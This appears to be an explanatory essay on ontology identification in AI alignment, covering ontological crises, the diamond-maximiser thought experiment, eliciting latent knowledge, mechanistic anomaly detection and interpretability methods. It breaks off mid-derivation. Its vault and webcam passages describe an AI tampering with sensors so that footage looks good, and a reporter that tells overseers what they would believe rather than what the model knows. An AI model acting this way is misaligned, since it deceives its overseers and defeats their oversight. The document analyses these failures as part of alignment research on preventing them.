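# Ontology identification in AI alignment, and how eliciting latent knowledge and mechanistic anomaly detection depend on it

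## What ontology identification asks

Ontology identification is the problem of finding out what concepts an AI system uses to represent the world and how they correspond to the ones people use. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their builders intend. The problem exists because modern AI systems learn their concepts in training rather than having them programmed by hand. Engineers choose a network's structure and a training objective, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights (often billions of numbers) until its outputs score well. The concepts the network learns this way may be close to human ones, or they may be ones that no language has a word for.

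A *world model* is whatever a person or machine uses to predict what will happen next. Someone who hears the kettle click off in the next room and gets up to make tea is using one. Its *ontology* is the set of variables and relations in which it represents the world: the kettle, the water, the water's temperature, and the rule that a kettle switches itself off when the water boils. (Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, but in computer science it means the way a particular system represents reality, as *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) explains.) The temperature is a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains or predicts what they do observe, in this case the click. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it processes one input, like the carried digits in a long multiplication.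 Anyone who runs the network can print out its activations, but it is hard to say what they represent.

### Goals that lose their object

The problem began as a worry about goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that uses a classical model of physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms and write the goal as a utility function, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The agent then switches to a quantum model because that model predicts better. Atoms are not basic objects in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so the utility function no longer refers to anything. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Pärnpuu compares it to a believer who helps the poor to follow the Bible, then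 loses her faith and must find another reason for the goal or drop it.

De Blanc's proposed remedy was to translate the goal from the old ontology, O₀, to the new one, O₁. The utility function U scores only the states of O₀, but with a map φ from new states to old ones, the agent can score a new state s by U(φ(s)). The map is probabilistic, so one new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. A search procedure looks for φ and a map back (written φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse) that let each model simulate the other. If T₀ and T₁ are the two models' transition probability tables for a given action, the procedure tries to make φ⁻¹T₀φ close to T₁ and φT₁φ⁻¹ close to T₀. It also tries to make the two models' sensor predictions match.

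His test case was a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five cells. The best of ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells (0.503 and 0.496). The translated goal gives a score of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other cell, which is surely what the programmers would have wanted.

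This is a very easy test, though, because in both models the agent's sensors detect when it has reached the right-hand end, so the sensor readings alone determine where the goal should map. Most things people care about have no sensor reading of their own. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, defined only for a certain class of ontologies and intractable for large ones. It also needs both ontologies written out in full as tables, and nobody has such a table for a trained network.

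### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the best-known statement of the problem, is an article from an online reference project that Eliezer Yudkowsky started for discussing AI safety. It asks for a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The goal is diamond because its definition seems precise: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal avoids the need to define complicated human values, but two difficulties remain.

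The first problem, the *unknown substrate*, is that people may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. A carbon atom contains six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks could consist of something physicists haven't found yet. The second, the *unknown representation*, is that a programmer might know exactly what diamond is and still not know where to find it in the agent's model of its surroundings.

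To show how bad the second difficulty is, Arbital uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensor readings. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts those readings. Suppose the most successful program contains, somewhere, an atom-by-atom model of the world. Its outputs are easy to read because they predict the bits that will arrive from a webcam. The rest is a black box, and there is no general rule for counting diamonds from its inner workings. If the agent is rewarded for webcam images of diamonds, it will seize control of the webcam and show it pictures of them.

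A programmer could instead force every hypothesis into a known format. For example, each atom could be a record with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. The program could then easily count diamond by finding the carbon atoms whose list contains exactly four other carbon atoms. This removes the unknown representation but runs into the unknown substrate, because the real universe does not consist of classical atoms. The agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms, so the simplest hypothesis that fits its data is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around that imaginary computer, and its behavior in the real universe would be hard to predict.

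Intuitively, an agent that discovers nuclear physics should reinterpret "carbon" as nuclei with six protons and carry on as before. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it. Rebinding also involves choices that facts alone can't settle. Once the model includes neutrons, someone has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon for making diamonds. The old definition doesn't settle this because whoever wrote it didn't know the question would arise.

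A realistic agent could not model every atom. It would think about wings when it does aerodynamics and about atoms when it does chemistry, and it would change its representations whenever it found more efficient ones. According to Arbital, this kind of change can be expected to cause trouble long before any discovery about quarks does. This seems right, because ordinary learning is enough to change an agent's representations. In 2016, Pärnpuu could still write that the problem did not yet matter in practice, since programmers could step in by hand whenever a system's representation needed changing. That defence is less useful for a large trained network, because its programmers never knew its ontology.

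### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a later thought experiment in which the goal is only to protect a single diamond from theft. The building that houses the diamond has far too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and forecasts what the cameras will show if the system takes those actions. The system searches through a great many action sequences. People (or a model trained to imitate their judgments) look at the forecast footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good.

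Suppose a robber comes. Under one plan, the doors lock, the robber leaves empty-handed and the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal. Under another, the robber takes the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it, so the footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The second plan is *sensor tampering*, which means making the measurements look good without making the measured thing good. AIXI's webcam was a larger-scale example of the same problem. The AI system doesn't need bad intentions to tamper, because a search for plans that produce good-looking footage will find tampering whenever it is an easy way to produce that footage.

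More cameras would help for a while, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* seeks a method that still works when the plans are too sophisticated for people to follow. The hope is to use information inside the predictor itself. Suppose the robber's screen later rips and the predictor forecasts the rip correctly. Something in its activations must then track the screen, even though nobody watching the early footage could tell that there was one. This information is called latent knowledge, and *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report it. The argument is strongest when the tampering leaves some trace in later footage. If it never does, a predictor could in principle learn that certain actions lead to pictures of a diamond without representing why.

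The example is appealing partly because the question people want answered is easy to understand. Everybody knows what it means for a diamond to be in a room or for a camera to show something false.

### Two mappings under one name

Getting from the predictor's activations to the answer "the diamond is gone" involves two steps, and it helps to give them separate names.

*Decomposition* is the mapping from a network's activations to the variables of the model's own ontology. In the vault example, its input is the list of numbers that the predictor computes for one plan. In one version from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor represents the room point by point, with one variable for each position (x, y, z) whose value is whatever occupies that position. Decomposition then outputs the values of all these variables. They show how the model has divided up the world, but not necessarily what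 each piece means to a person. With a less familiar ontology, the output might show that variable 4,017 has an unusual value, and no one would know that this variable is about the screen.

*Translation* is the mapping from the model's ontology to human concepts. In the same example, the human concept is a separate variable, "where is the diamond?", with possible values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Translation searches the point-by-point values for the diamond's position and checks which of the human options it falls under. It returns "inside a robber's pack", whatever the footage looks like.

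In practice, both steps may happen at once. A *reporter*, a function that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language, can go from activations to English without anyone seeing the model's variables. It can also answer as a person who had watched the footage would, without translating the predictor's internal state. A correct answer therefore does not show that people have found the model's ontology. The distinction between the steps still matters because a method can need one of the mappings and not the other.

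Researchers disagree about whether "ontology identification" means extracting a model's ontology or translating it into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues emphasize translation. They reserve the term for the special case in which the learned model already takes the form of inference in a probabilistic model, a network of variables with known dependencies between them, so that the key challenge is to work out how it corresponds to the human's model. They said they did not know whether this case covered 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Other alignment writers use the term for eliciting the ontology from the network, and treat relating it to human concepts and values as a separate problem, *ontology mismatch*. Pärnpuu, following de Blanc and Arbital, uses the term in an older sense, for the task of keeping a goal's effect in the world the same while the agent's ontology changes.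 This task is mostly translation, done so that the agent's utility function still applies. Two researchers who both report progress on "ontology identification" may therefore have worked on problems with little in common. In its broad sense, the term covers both extraction and translation.

How hard the translation is depends on how far apart the two ontologies are. Translation is easy when it can go through positions in a room. Christiano and colleagues consider worse cases, such as a person who thinks in solid objects and a model that represents only atoms, or a model that forecasts society by principles that never mention what any individual believes. They find the first of these cases useful to consider but not very likely. They worry most about a messy mismatch, where the model's internal computations are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts and might not look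 like abstractions to a person at all. Some later researchers take a gap for granted. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, argue from that premise for coining new words to cover the difference between human and machine concepts, but the size of that difference is an empirical question.

There may be a way to protect the diamond that avoids the gap. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 follow-up, proposes starting with cases in which the diamond stays on camera because it is still there, and finding the mechanism inside the predictor that normally produces such footage. For a new plan, the method checks whether the same mechanism is at work. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same, but no longer because light keeps reflecting off one stable arrangement of atoms. This difference could trigger an alarm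 even if nobody has worked out which of the predictor's variables stand for a diamond. The post presents this method, *mechanistic anomaly detection* (MAD), as a strategy for ELK.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) seem to depend on different parts of ontology identification, though this claim needs testing. ELK requires a translation because its answers must be in human terms, while MAD requires only a decomposition because it involves detecting that an unusual mechanism produced the footage, without identifying what that mechanism is about.

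## Whether a network has one ontology that can be found

Even a method that needs only a decomposition of a network's activations requires that one exist and can be found. If several sets of variables describe the activations equally well, someone has to choose among them, and that choice may determine which mechanisms look normal.

### When a variable belongs to the model

If a researcher claims that certain variables are the model's own, anyone should be able to compute the variables' values from the activations. Changing a variable inside the network should change the network's behavior in the way the variable's supposed role predicts. The researcher's account should also predict the network's behavior on inputs that weren't used to develop the account.

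Computability from the activations is a weak condition on its own, because activations usually retain a lot of information about the input. A *probe*, a small model trained to read some property off the activations, can therefore often recover things that the network never uses. For example, the activations of the vault's predictor might let a probe count the red pixels in the last frame, even if no later step depends on that number.

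*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts a stricter test for whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, removing that information must make the network worse at its task, and transplanting the information from another input must be able to make the network get the property wrong. If some activations in the vault's predictor represent the robber's screen, then copying them into the predictor while it processes a plan without a screen should make it forecast a rip in a screen that isn't there.

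### One function, two sets of variables

An arithmetic example shows why even transplants may leave the question open. Suppose a network takes two non-negative numbers, x and y, and outputs x² − y². It could square both numbers and subtract. It could also compute the sum u = x + y and the difference v = x − y and multiply them, since uv = x² − y². For x = 3 and y = 1, the first method gives 9 − 1 = 8 and the second gives 4 × 2 = 8. The two methods agree on every input, so input and output data alone can't show which one the network uses.

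Changing a network's internal activations can help show what its neurons represent. Suppose the middle layer has two neurons, and on this input their activations are 4 and 2. A researcher runs the network on a second input, x = 5 and y = 2, where the activations are 7 and 3, and copies the 7 over the 4 in the first run. The output becomes 7 × 2 = 14. If the neurons had held x² and y², copying the first activation would have given 25 − 1 = 24, so the experiment can tell the two networks apart.

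It can't rule out squares as a description of the network, though, because the two neurons could carry x² jointly. To change x² from 9 to 25 and leave y² at 1, we write 6 and 4 into the neurons, because those are the sum and difference of 5 and 1. The output is then 24, as the squares hypothesis predicts, and every other experiment of this kind also matches its predictions. Concluding that the network uses u and v instead of squares requires assuming that each variable has its own neuron.

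### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is the formal version of this kind of matching. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define when a physical system or a network carries out a given algorithm. They treat both the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a map τ from network states to algorithm states, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

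τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the maps cover. In words, a researcher gets the same result by intervening on the network and then translating its state as by translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In the arithmetic example, τ turns the activations 6 and 4 into the squares 25 and 1, and both routes end at 24.

A variable can span several neurons. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network checks whether two binary inputs match. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 when the inputs match, and exactly one is 1 when they don't, so identifying a match requires reading both neurons.

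Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new values and assigns a separate group of them to each of the algorithm's variables. To test a variable, they apply the map to two runs, copy the variable's group from one run into the other, apply the inverse map and let the network finish running. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A common method, distributed alignment search, starts from a hypothesized algorithm and trains the alignment map to make the outputs match as closely as possible.

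*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented. Locating the variables requires a further rule about which groupings count. If each variable must have its own neurons, only u and v qualify in the arithmetic example. If the alignment map may also rotate the axes, the squares qualify too, because turning the (u, v) plane by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. Most researchers allow rotations because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

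### Counting the explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens in networks that learned their own solution. The networks are small enough to check the alternatives by brute force. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed the network's *circuits*, which are subsets of its neurons and connections, and ran each one without the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 on average. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. This search found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention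 accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

These numbers may partly reflect how simple XOR is. It has four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so an explanation needs to get only four kinds of case right. Results from other networks are mixed on whether the problem lessens in more realistic settings. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have only ten neurons, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

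Some of this ambiguity comes from testing too little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two internal nodes, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behavior, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't resolve the ambiguity, but intervening on single nodes does. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the A-only circuit outputs 0. The same test on B rules out the B-only circuit, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. In a large network, however, a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody has a general method for choosing interventions that would expose all such pathways.

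The components an experiment finds also depend on the kind of intervention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when pathways run in parallel, corrupting one component at a time reveals only the output, because each pathway compensates for the other. Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run reveals them all. When the components work in series, the results are reversed. This is a practical worry for language models, and the paper cites earlier work which found that several circuits in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time.

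Follow-up work in 2026 moved from toy networks to pretrained models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies language models from three families answering natural-language questions. It takes the group of neurons that an explanation of the answer would normally report and tests every subset of that group. Rival explanations are common when the model is uncertain of its answer and rarer when it is confident. This is more encouraging than the XOR result, although the search covers only subsets of one group and could miss rivals elsewhere in the network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes another kind of instability, in which replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others that illustrate the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

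A decomposition found for one network may also fail to carry over to another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All reach 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of neurons that carries the answer, as judged by a 90% transplant test, has two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Researchers might therefore have to find a system's variables again after retraining it.

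Méloux and colleagues point out that when a network has several correct explanations, one can take a pragmatic view and ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different basic quantities but predict the same experiments. For anomaly detection, though, the choice of explanation can matter, because a detector may flag different inputs depending on which variables it uses. Suppose a network computes x² − y², and in all the reference data x and y lie between 0 and 10 and never add up to more than 10. If a new input has x = y = 9, both squares are 81, which is within their normal range, and the output, 0, is familiar, but the sum is 18. A detector that checks each variable against its usual range would raise an alarm if its variables were x + y and x − y,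 but not if they were x² and y². A detector that also checked how the variables vary together could catch the anomaly with either pair.

### Maps that can find anything

The squares hypothesis needed only a rotation as its alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers alignment maps that can be any invertible function. It proves that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least under transplants between runs on real inputs.

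The two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some setting of the activations produces any desired output. Roughly speaking, these let the map recover the input from the activations, store the values the algorithm requires, and produce new activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, and that it solves the task. Most of these assumptions are plausible for language models, though not certain.

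A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that it can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps. Their main test with language models used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a sufficiently complex map, the algorithm fitted the largest language model they tested, a version of Pythia with 410 million weights, almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training, when the weights were random. A random network has no algorithm for this task, so the alignment map must have supplied it.

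The maps passed a normal check for overfitting, in which the researchers measured accuracy on transplants not used in training, but they failed when the test sentences contained new names. Explanations therefore need testing on new inputs, and those inputs must be new in the right way. A similar looseness could let a reporter score well without reading what the predictor knows, which is a problem for translation.

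An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues restricted the map to a linear one (in practice, a rotation or reflection), the fit was good only in the fully trained model and roughly tracked the model's accuracy on the task. This is some of the better evidence that training creates structure for researchers to find, since a simple map depends more on structure already in the network. Sutter and colleagues found this argument appealing but said they could not formalize it. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. The dilemma in their title is that researchers may miss real variables if they restrict the map too much, but may find variables the network doesn't have if they restrict it too little. No principle yet determines how much to restrict it.

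Linear maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they can discover "parasite" features, which combine causally unrelated features of the network to imitate the variable the researcher hypothesized. In one grammatical agreement task, the more flexible linear maps risked making the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Plain rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in the harder tasks. It seems that no class of maps is reliable by itself, and that researchers need to check separately whether the network normally uses a pathway they have found.

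### Sparse autoencoders as candidate ontologies

Alignment maps require someone to guess the algorithm first, which is not much use if the network's concepts are unfamiliar. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no guess. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations x of the original as a sum of a few items from a long dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space, each fᵢ(x) is how strongly that item is present in the input x, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and using many items at once. The items, called latents, are often interpretable, for example because they are active mainly on text about a single subject. A complete list of them would closely resemble a network's ontology.

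In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the list is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They also used two existing SAEs for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B.

To test completeness, they added latents one at a time from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. One dictionary of 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary of 768 had no similar latent. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Other latents from the larger dictionary only repeated information that the smaller one already contained.

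A large dictionary can still miss the network's real features, because it has room for latents that represent combinations of them. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe any colored shape using two, one for the color and one for the shape. A dictionary with nine can have a latent for each combination and describe a blue square using one. The penalty on using many latents at once favors the second dictionary, even if the network handles color and shape separately.

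Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training another SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their larger dictionaries. The new SAE broke the latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's pieces and asked it to pick the latent from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain information that its pieces don't capture.

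These results are stronger evidence against SAEs as a way to find the ontology than against the existence of one. The blue-square problem comes from the training penalty, and a different method might avoid it. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Some of the disagreement between dictionaries is also harmless, since a person can think about both blue squares and blueness without having two rival ontologies. But a short reconstruction is only evidence that someone can compute the latents from the activations. A researcher would still have to intervene on the network to show that it uses "blue square" as a unit.

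### Whether there is an ontology to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the optimistic case in two parts, and they argue for the first, that networks contain explanations of their own behavior. The world has regularities, so data about it can be compressed. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's movements. A network that succeeds on new data must have learned some of these regularities instead of memorizing examples. The resulting structure inside the network causes its outputs, so it explains them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of this structure the *ur-explanation*. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer, which is a stricter standard than getting the outputs right.

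This argument gives a good reason to expect structure, but it gives weaker support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that the structure is unique. A network that has learned x² − y² works on new numbers whether one describes it with squares or with sums and differences, so generalization doesn't pick out one set of variables. The complete record of weights and activations is unique, but it doesn't explain anything. Ambiguity arises when people compress that record, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a good compression depends on what the interpreter already understands and how much precision they need. They also note that using an SAE assumes that the network's features are sparse and linear.

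The second part, the *principle of explanatory optimism*, is a conjecture, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true. In its strong form, it says that people could understand everything important for the behavior of an intelligent system, provided that the system belongs to a suitable complexity class, which nobody has yet defined. In its weak form, it says they could understand most of what is important. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which people could not understand with any amount of effort or explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the idea to computational universality. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other, and people with enough time, notes and tools might similarly be able to understand any mind of the relevant class. But a person could simulate the vault predictor by doing all of its arithmetic with pencil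 and paper, and still not understand that the arithmetic was about a diamond.

Other people doubt that networks have ontologies at all. The idea of an ontology suggests that a mind first describes its surroundings in terms of objects and then reasons about them. This picture comes largely from introspection and may not be accurate even for humans. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to work this way. An image classifier might combine edges into textures and textures into parts, with each layer filtering the previous layer's output, and there may be no point where description ends and reasoning begins. One could draw the line after any layer, and each choice would give a different ontology.

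This is a fair objection to looking for a single layer that holds the world model. But the three conditions for a variable to be the model's own don't require two stages, and variables in different layers can meet them. By that standard even a light sensor has an ontology, with one variable that can be bright or dark. There is evidence that some networks have much richer ontologies. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello represented the state of the board.

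How much of a network's behavior such variables account for probably differs between networks and between tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may sometimes rely on memorized answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb. For example, the vault's predictor might forecast the ripped screen with hundreds of small rules, each for a particular camera angle and kind of light. A correct decomposition would list all those rules, but none of its variables would represent the screen.

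## Translating a model's knowledge into human terms

Even if researchers have identified which variables the vault predictor uses, and some of them track the robber's screen, people still need a way to translate those variables into the answer "the diamond is gone". The obvious approach is to train a reporter on questions people can already answer and hope it also answers harder ones correctly. The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues is mostly about why this might fail and what might fix it.

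### Training a reporter

In the eliciting latent knowledge setup, the predictor first infers what is happening, then turns the result into a forecast video. The reporter, a second output attached to the first stage, answers questions using the predictor's internal state, z.

To get training data, people let a weak AI system run the vault. Its plans are simple enough that a person who sees the actions and the footage can tell what happened. For each plan, a person asks a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and scores the reporter's answer, with 0 for a good answer and a higher number for a bad one. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then adjusts the reporter's weights to reduce the average score:

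loss = average of score(question, reporter's answer from z)

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained to answer questions would describe what the predictor knows. The predictor already has to represent the situation in order to forecast the footage, so the most natural way to answer questions might be to put that representation into words. They also want a solution to use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone and to keep the forecasts about as good, since otherwise developers would have a reason to leave the reporter out.

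### What counts as a failure

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests proposals with a two-player game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which this training could produce a reporter that gives bad answers. The builder can reply that the situation is impossible or that the training wouldn't fail in it. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new proposal. The breaker's situation has to be plausible but doesn't have to be likely, so a single counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal.

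Christiano and colleagues chose this very demanding standard because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterward, leaving people too little time to find another. The standard is also quick to apply, since two people can try out many proposals on paper in the time one experiment takes. The drawback is that a proposal can fail this test and still work on every network anyone actually builds.

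For a case to count as a counterexample, the model must understand the question, the answer must be clearly wrong, and the model must have the information that shows it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues judge whether a model has knowledge case by case, without defining the term. A strong sign of a counterexample is that the predictor correctly forecasts the effects of an event while the reporter's answer is that the event didn't happen.

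The problem is much narrower if only clearly wrong answers count as failures. Suppose a model represents the world only as constantly changing physical fields, and at 7:06 someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on at 7:05. The model should normally say yes. If somebody had swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be clearly wrong to answer that the chair had just been standing there. If they had replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people could disagree about whether it was still the same chair, and a solution to ELK wouldn't have to settle that. It would still be false to say that nothing had happened to the chair.

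Some worrying events fall outside the problem. If tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number, the model may attribute his answer to chance, because people have no better explanation for it. But if the machines have replaced his memory and make him say that the capital of France is Paris, "he learned it in school" is clearly false. Christiano and colleagues think these limited answers may be enough for safety, because people who are alive, well and free to think can work out the harder questions later. Manipulation is a difficulty for this view, because a cleverly chosen advertisement could slowly change someone's values without making any straightforward answer false. Christiano and colleagues have only a rough idea of how to deal with that.

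### Two reporters with the same score

The *direct translator* is a reporter that answers according to what the predictor's internal state represents as true. The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. This is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?":

| | Cameras show a diamond | Cameras show no diamond |
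|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | In the labeled data. Direct translator: yes. Human simulator: yes. | Not in the labeled data. Direct translator: yes. Human simulator: no. |
| Diamond absent | Not in the labeled data. Direct translator: no. Human simulator: yes. | In the labeled data. Direct translator: no. Human simulator: no. |

People can label a case confidently only if they can tell what happened, so in this simple version all the labels come from cases in which the cameras are right. The two reporters agree on those cases, so they have the same loss. The weak AI system may sometimes tamper with a camera, but only in ways that people notice, and then the human simulator reports the tampering too. The reporters differ when the tampering fools people, which is when people most need the answer.

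Nobody knows whether gradient descent would find the direct translator or the human simulator. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside. Such errors can be reduced, for example by penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and even perfect labels would fit both the direct translator and the human simulator.

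*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. It considers agents that perform optimally in training and an evaluator who rewards whichever answer the evaluator thinks is most likely true. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every such agent will report the evaluator's beliefs instead of its own. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might label code as correct or incorrect and get every label right. A model trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

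The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training can produce a dishonest agent, and it covers only training methods that don't favor any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training probably does favor some, for example those that compute simpler functions. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so the ambiguity exists even without a gap between ontologies. A gap makes this worse by removing one reason to expect training to favor the direct translator.

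### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues first consider whether better data could separate the two reporters. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a colleague who is watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, so training penalizes it.

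Training could still find a better human simulator, one that answers as an observer would after checking all hundred flaws. This simulator would give the right answer whenever the attack relies on something people could have thought of, but it would fail if the AI system exploited a physical effect in transistors that no person knows about. No human operator could have put such an attack into the training data.

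People could also learn more about the world, perhaps with help from AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest. Even so, gradient descent may produce some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than any process people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. With limited computation, people would still not understand some of what the predictor represents.

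Their most ambitious idea is *imitative generalization*, which searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. People then adopt the new picture and use it to label the data. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the picture that predicts best might not include concepts like "diamond" or "robber". People could then forecast the footage very well without knowing how to use the new picture to say where the diamond is. They would have to work out how the new variables correspond to the old ones, which is the translation problem again.

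### When the ontologies differ

A case with no difference in ontology helps show how such a difference affects training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a *Bayes net*, a probabilistic model in which each variable depends on certain others. Both can infer from footage how likely different values of the unseen variables are. If both nets have a variable for the diamond's location, the direct translator only has to look up its value, while the human simulator has to reason backward from the footage through everything a person believes about cameras, robbers and diamonds. Any preference for short or fast reporters would therefore favor the direct translator.

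Now suppose that the predictor represents only atoms. Let s′ be a state in the predictor's model, which gives the position of every atom, and let s be a state in the human's model, which lists objects such as diamonds and screens. Let O′(s′) and O(s) be the footage that each state would produce. The direct translator needs a map c that turns the atoms into objects:

s = c(s′)

The human simulator does without c. It computes the footage O′(s′) and then finds how probable a person would consider each state s that could have produced it:

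P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

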